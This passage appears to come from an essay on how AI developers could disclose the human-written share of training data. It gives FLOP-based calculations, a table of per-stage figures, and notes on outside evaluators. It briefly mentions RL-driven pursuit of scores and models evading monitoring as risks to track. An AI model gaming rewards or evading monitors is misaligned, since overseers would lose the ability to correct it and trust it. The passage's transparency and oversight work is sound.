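A single headline figure is easy to follow from one model to the next. FLOP are the best basis for it, because they include RL and don't depend on batch size or chip speed. An outsider can calculate it from just the numbers of human tokens, other dataset tokens and rollout tokens used in updates. A company could keep these numbers secret and publish two ratios instead. If people wrote 70% of the pretraining tokens, and the rollouts have 10% as many tokens as the pretraining data, the human share is (6 × 0.7) / (6 + 8 × 0.1), or 62%, whatever the size of the run. Any midtraining or fine-tuning would need the same two ratios.

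The other headline figures require different information. Counting gradient updates requires the batch size for every stage, and counting GPU-hours requires records of chip time. Measuring influence requires the behavior chosen for measurement, the rule for sharing credit, and results from models trained with and without the human text.

Any headline figure can be the same for very different training runs. The stylized run is 64% human by tokens. A run with 7 trillion human tokens, no synthetic text and 4 trillion tokens of rollouts is also 64% human, but it has four times as much RL. Counting FLOP separates the two only slightly, at 62% and 57%. Neither count shows the fourfold difference, which would matter to someone worried about the pursuit of scores.

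A few figures reported by stage would show it:

| Figure | Expectation it bears on | What the developer has to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Unique human tokens and average passes over them | Human-like concepts | The size, author and number of passes for each dataset, with the error rate of any filter for AI-written text |
| Human share of tokens in each stage, and in the last billion before RL | Human-like values | The order of the data, and who wrote the fine-tuning examples |
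| Rollout tokens relative to pretraining tokens | Readable reasoning, pursuit of scores | Rollouts used in updates, and any other text the model trained on during RL |
| RL behind the synthetic data | Pursuit of scores | Which models wrote the data, how much each wrote, and how much RL each had |
| Test results before and after RL | All of them | The tests, the number of attempts, and access to the checkpoints for an evaluator |

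Several figures are harder to manipulate than one, because moving data raises one figure and lowers another. If a developer shifts all its synthetic text into midtraining, pretraining becomes 100% human, but the next row shows a midtraining stage with no human text. Separate figures can also show which expectation has become less safe to rely on. But a company can advertise whichever number looks best, so developers would have to agree on the set in advance and publish all of it for every model.

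Comparing versions of one developer's models is probably more useful at first than comparing companies. Mowshowitz makes this point about loss, which is hard to compare across companies because tokenizers and datasets differ, and human shares have the same problem. If the human share falls from 70% to 40% between two models counted in the same way, the fall needs an explanation, even if another company counts its 40% differently.

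Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Pachocki says that publishing OpenAI's losses showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, and a list of datasets would reveal far more. An outside evaluator could check the records and publish only the resulting figures. According to 机器之心, both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, outside reviewers with access similar to an employee's. Kaplan wants them to test unreleased internal models. The same evaluators could count rollouts and run tests on checkpoints.

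Some important changes would not appear in any of these figures. AI agents could choose the human-written pages, design the RL environments and decide when to stop training, and the human share would be the same as if people had made those decisions. Kaplan proposes tracking how well models evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, in addition to loss and general capability. Lorica likewise plans to watch AI's share of the work that goes into building new models, and whether people's ability to monitor these systems is improving.
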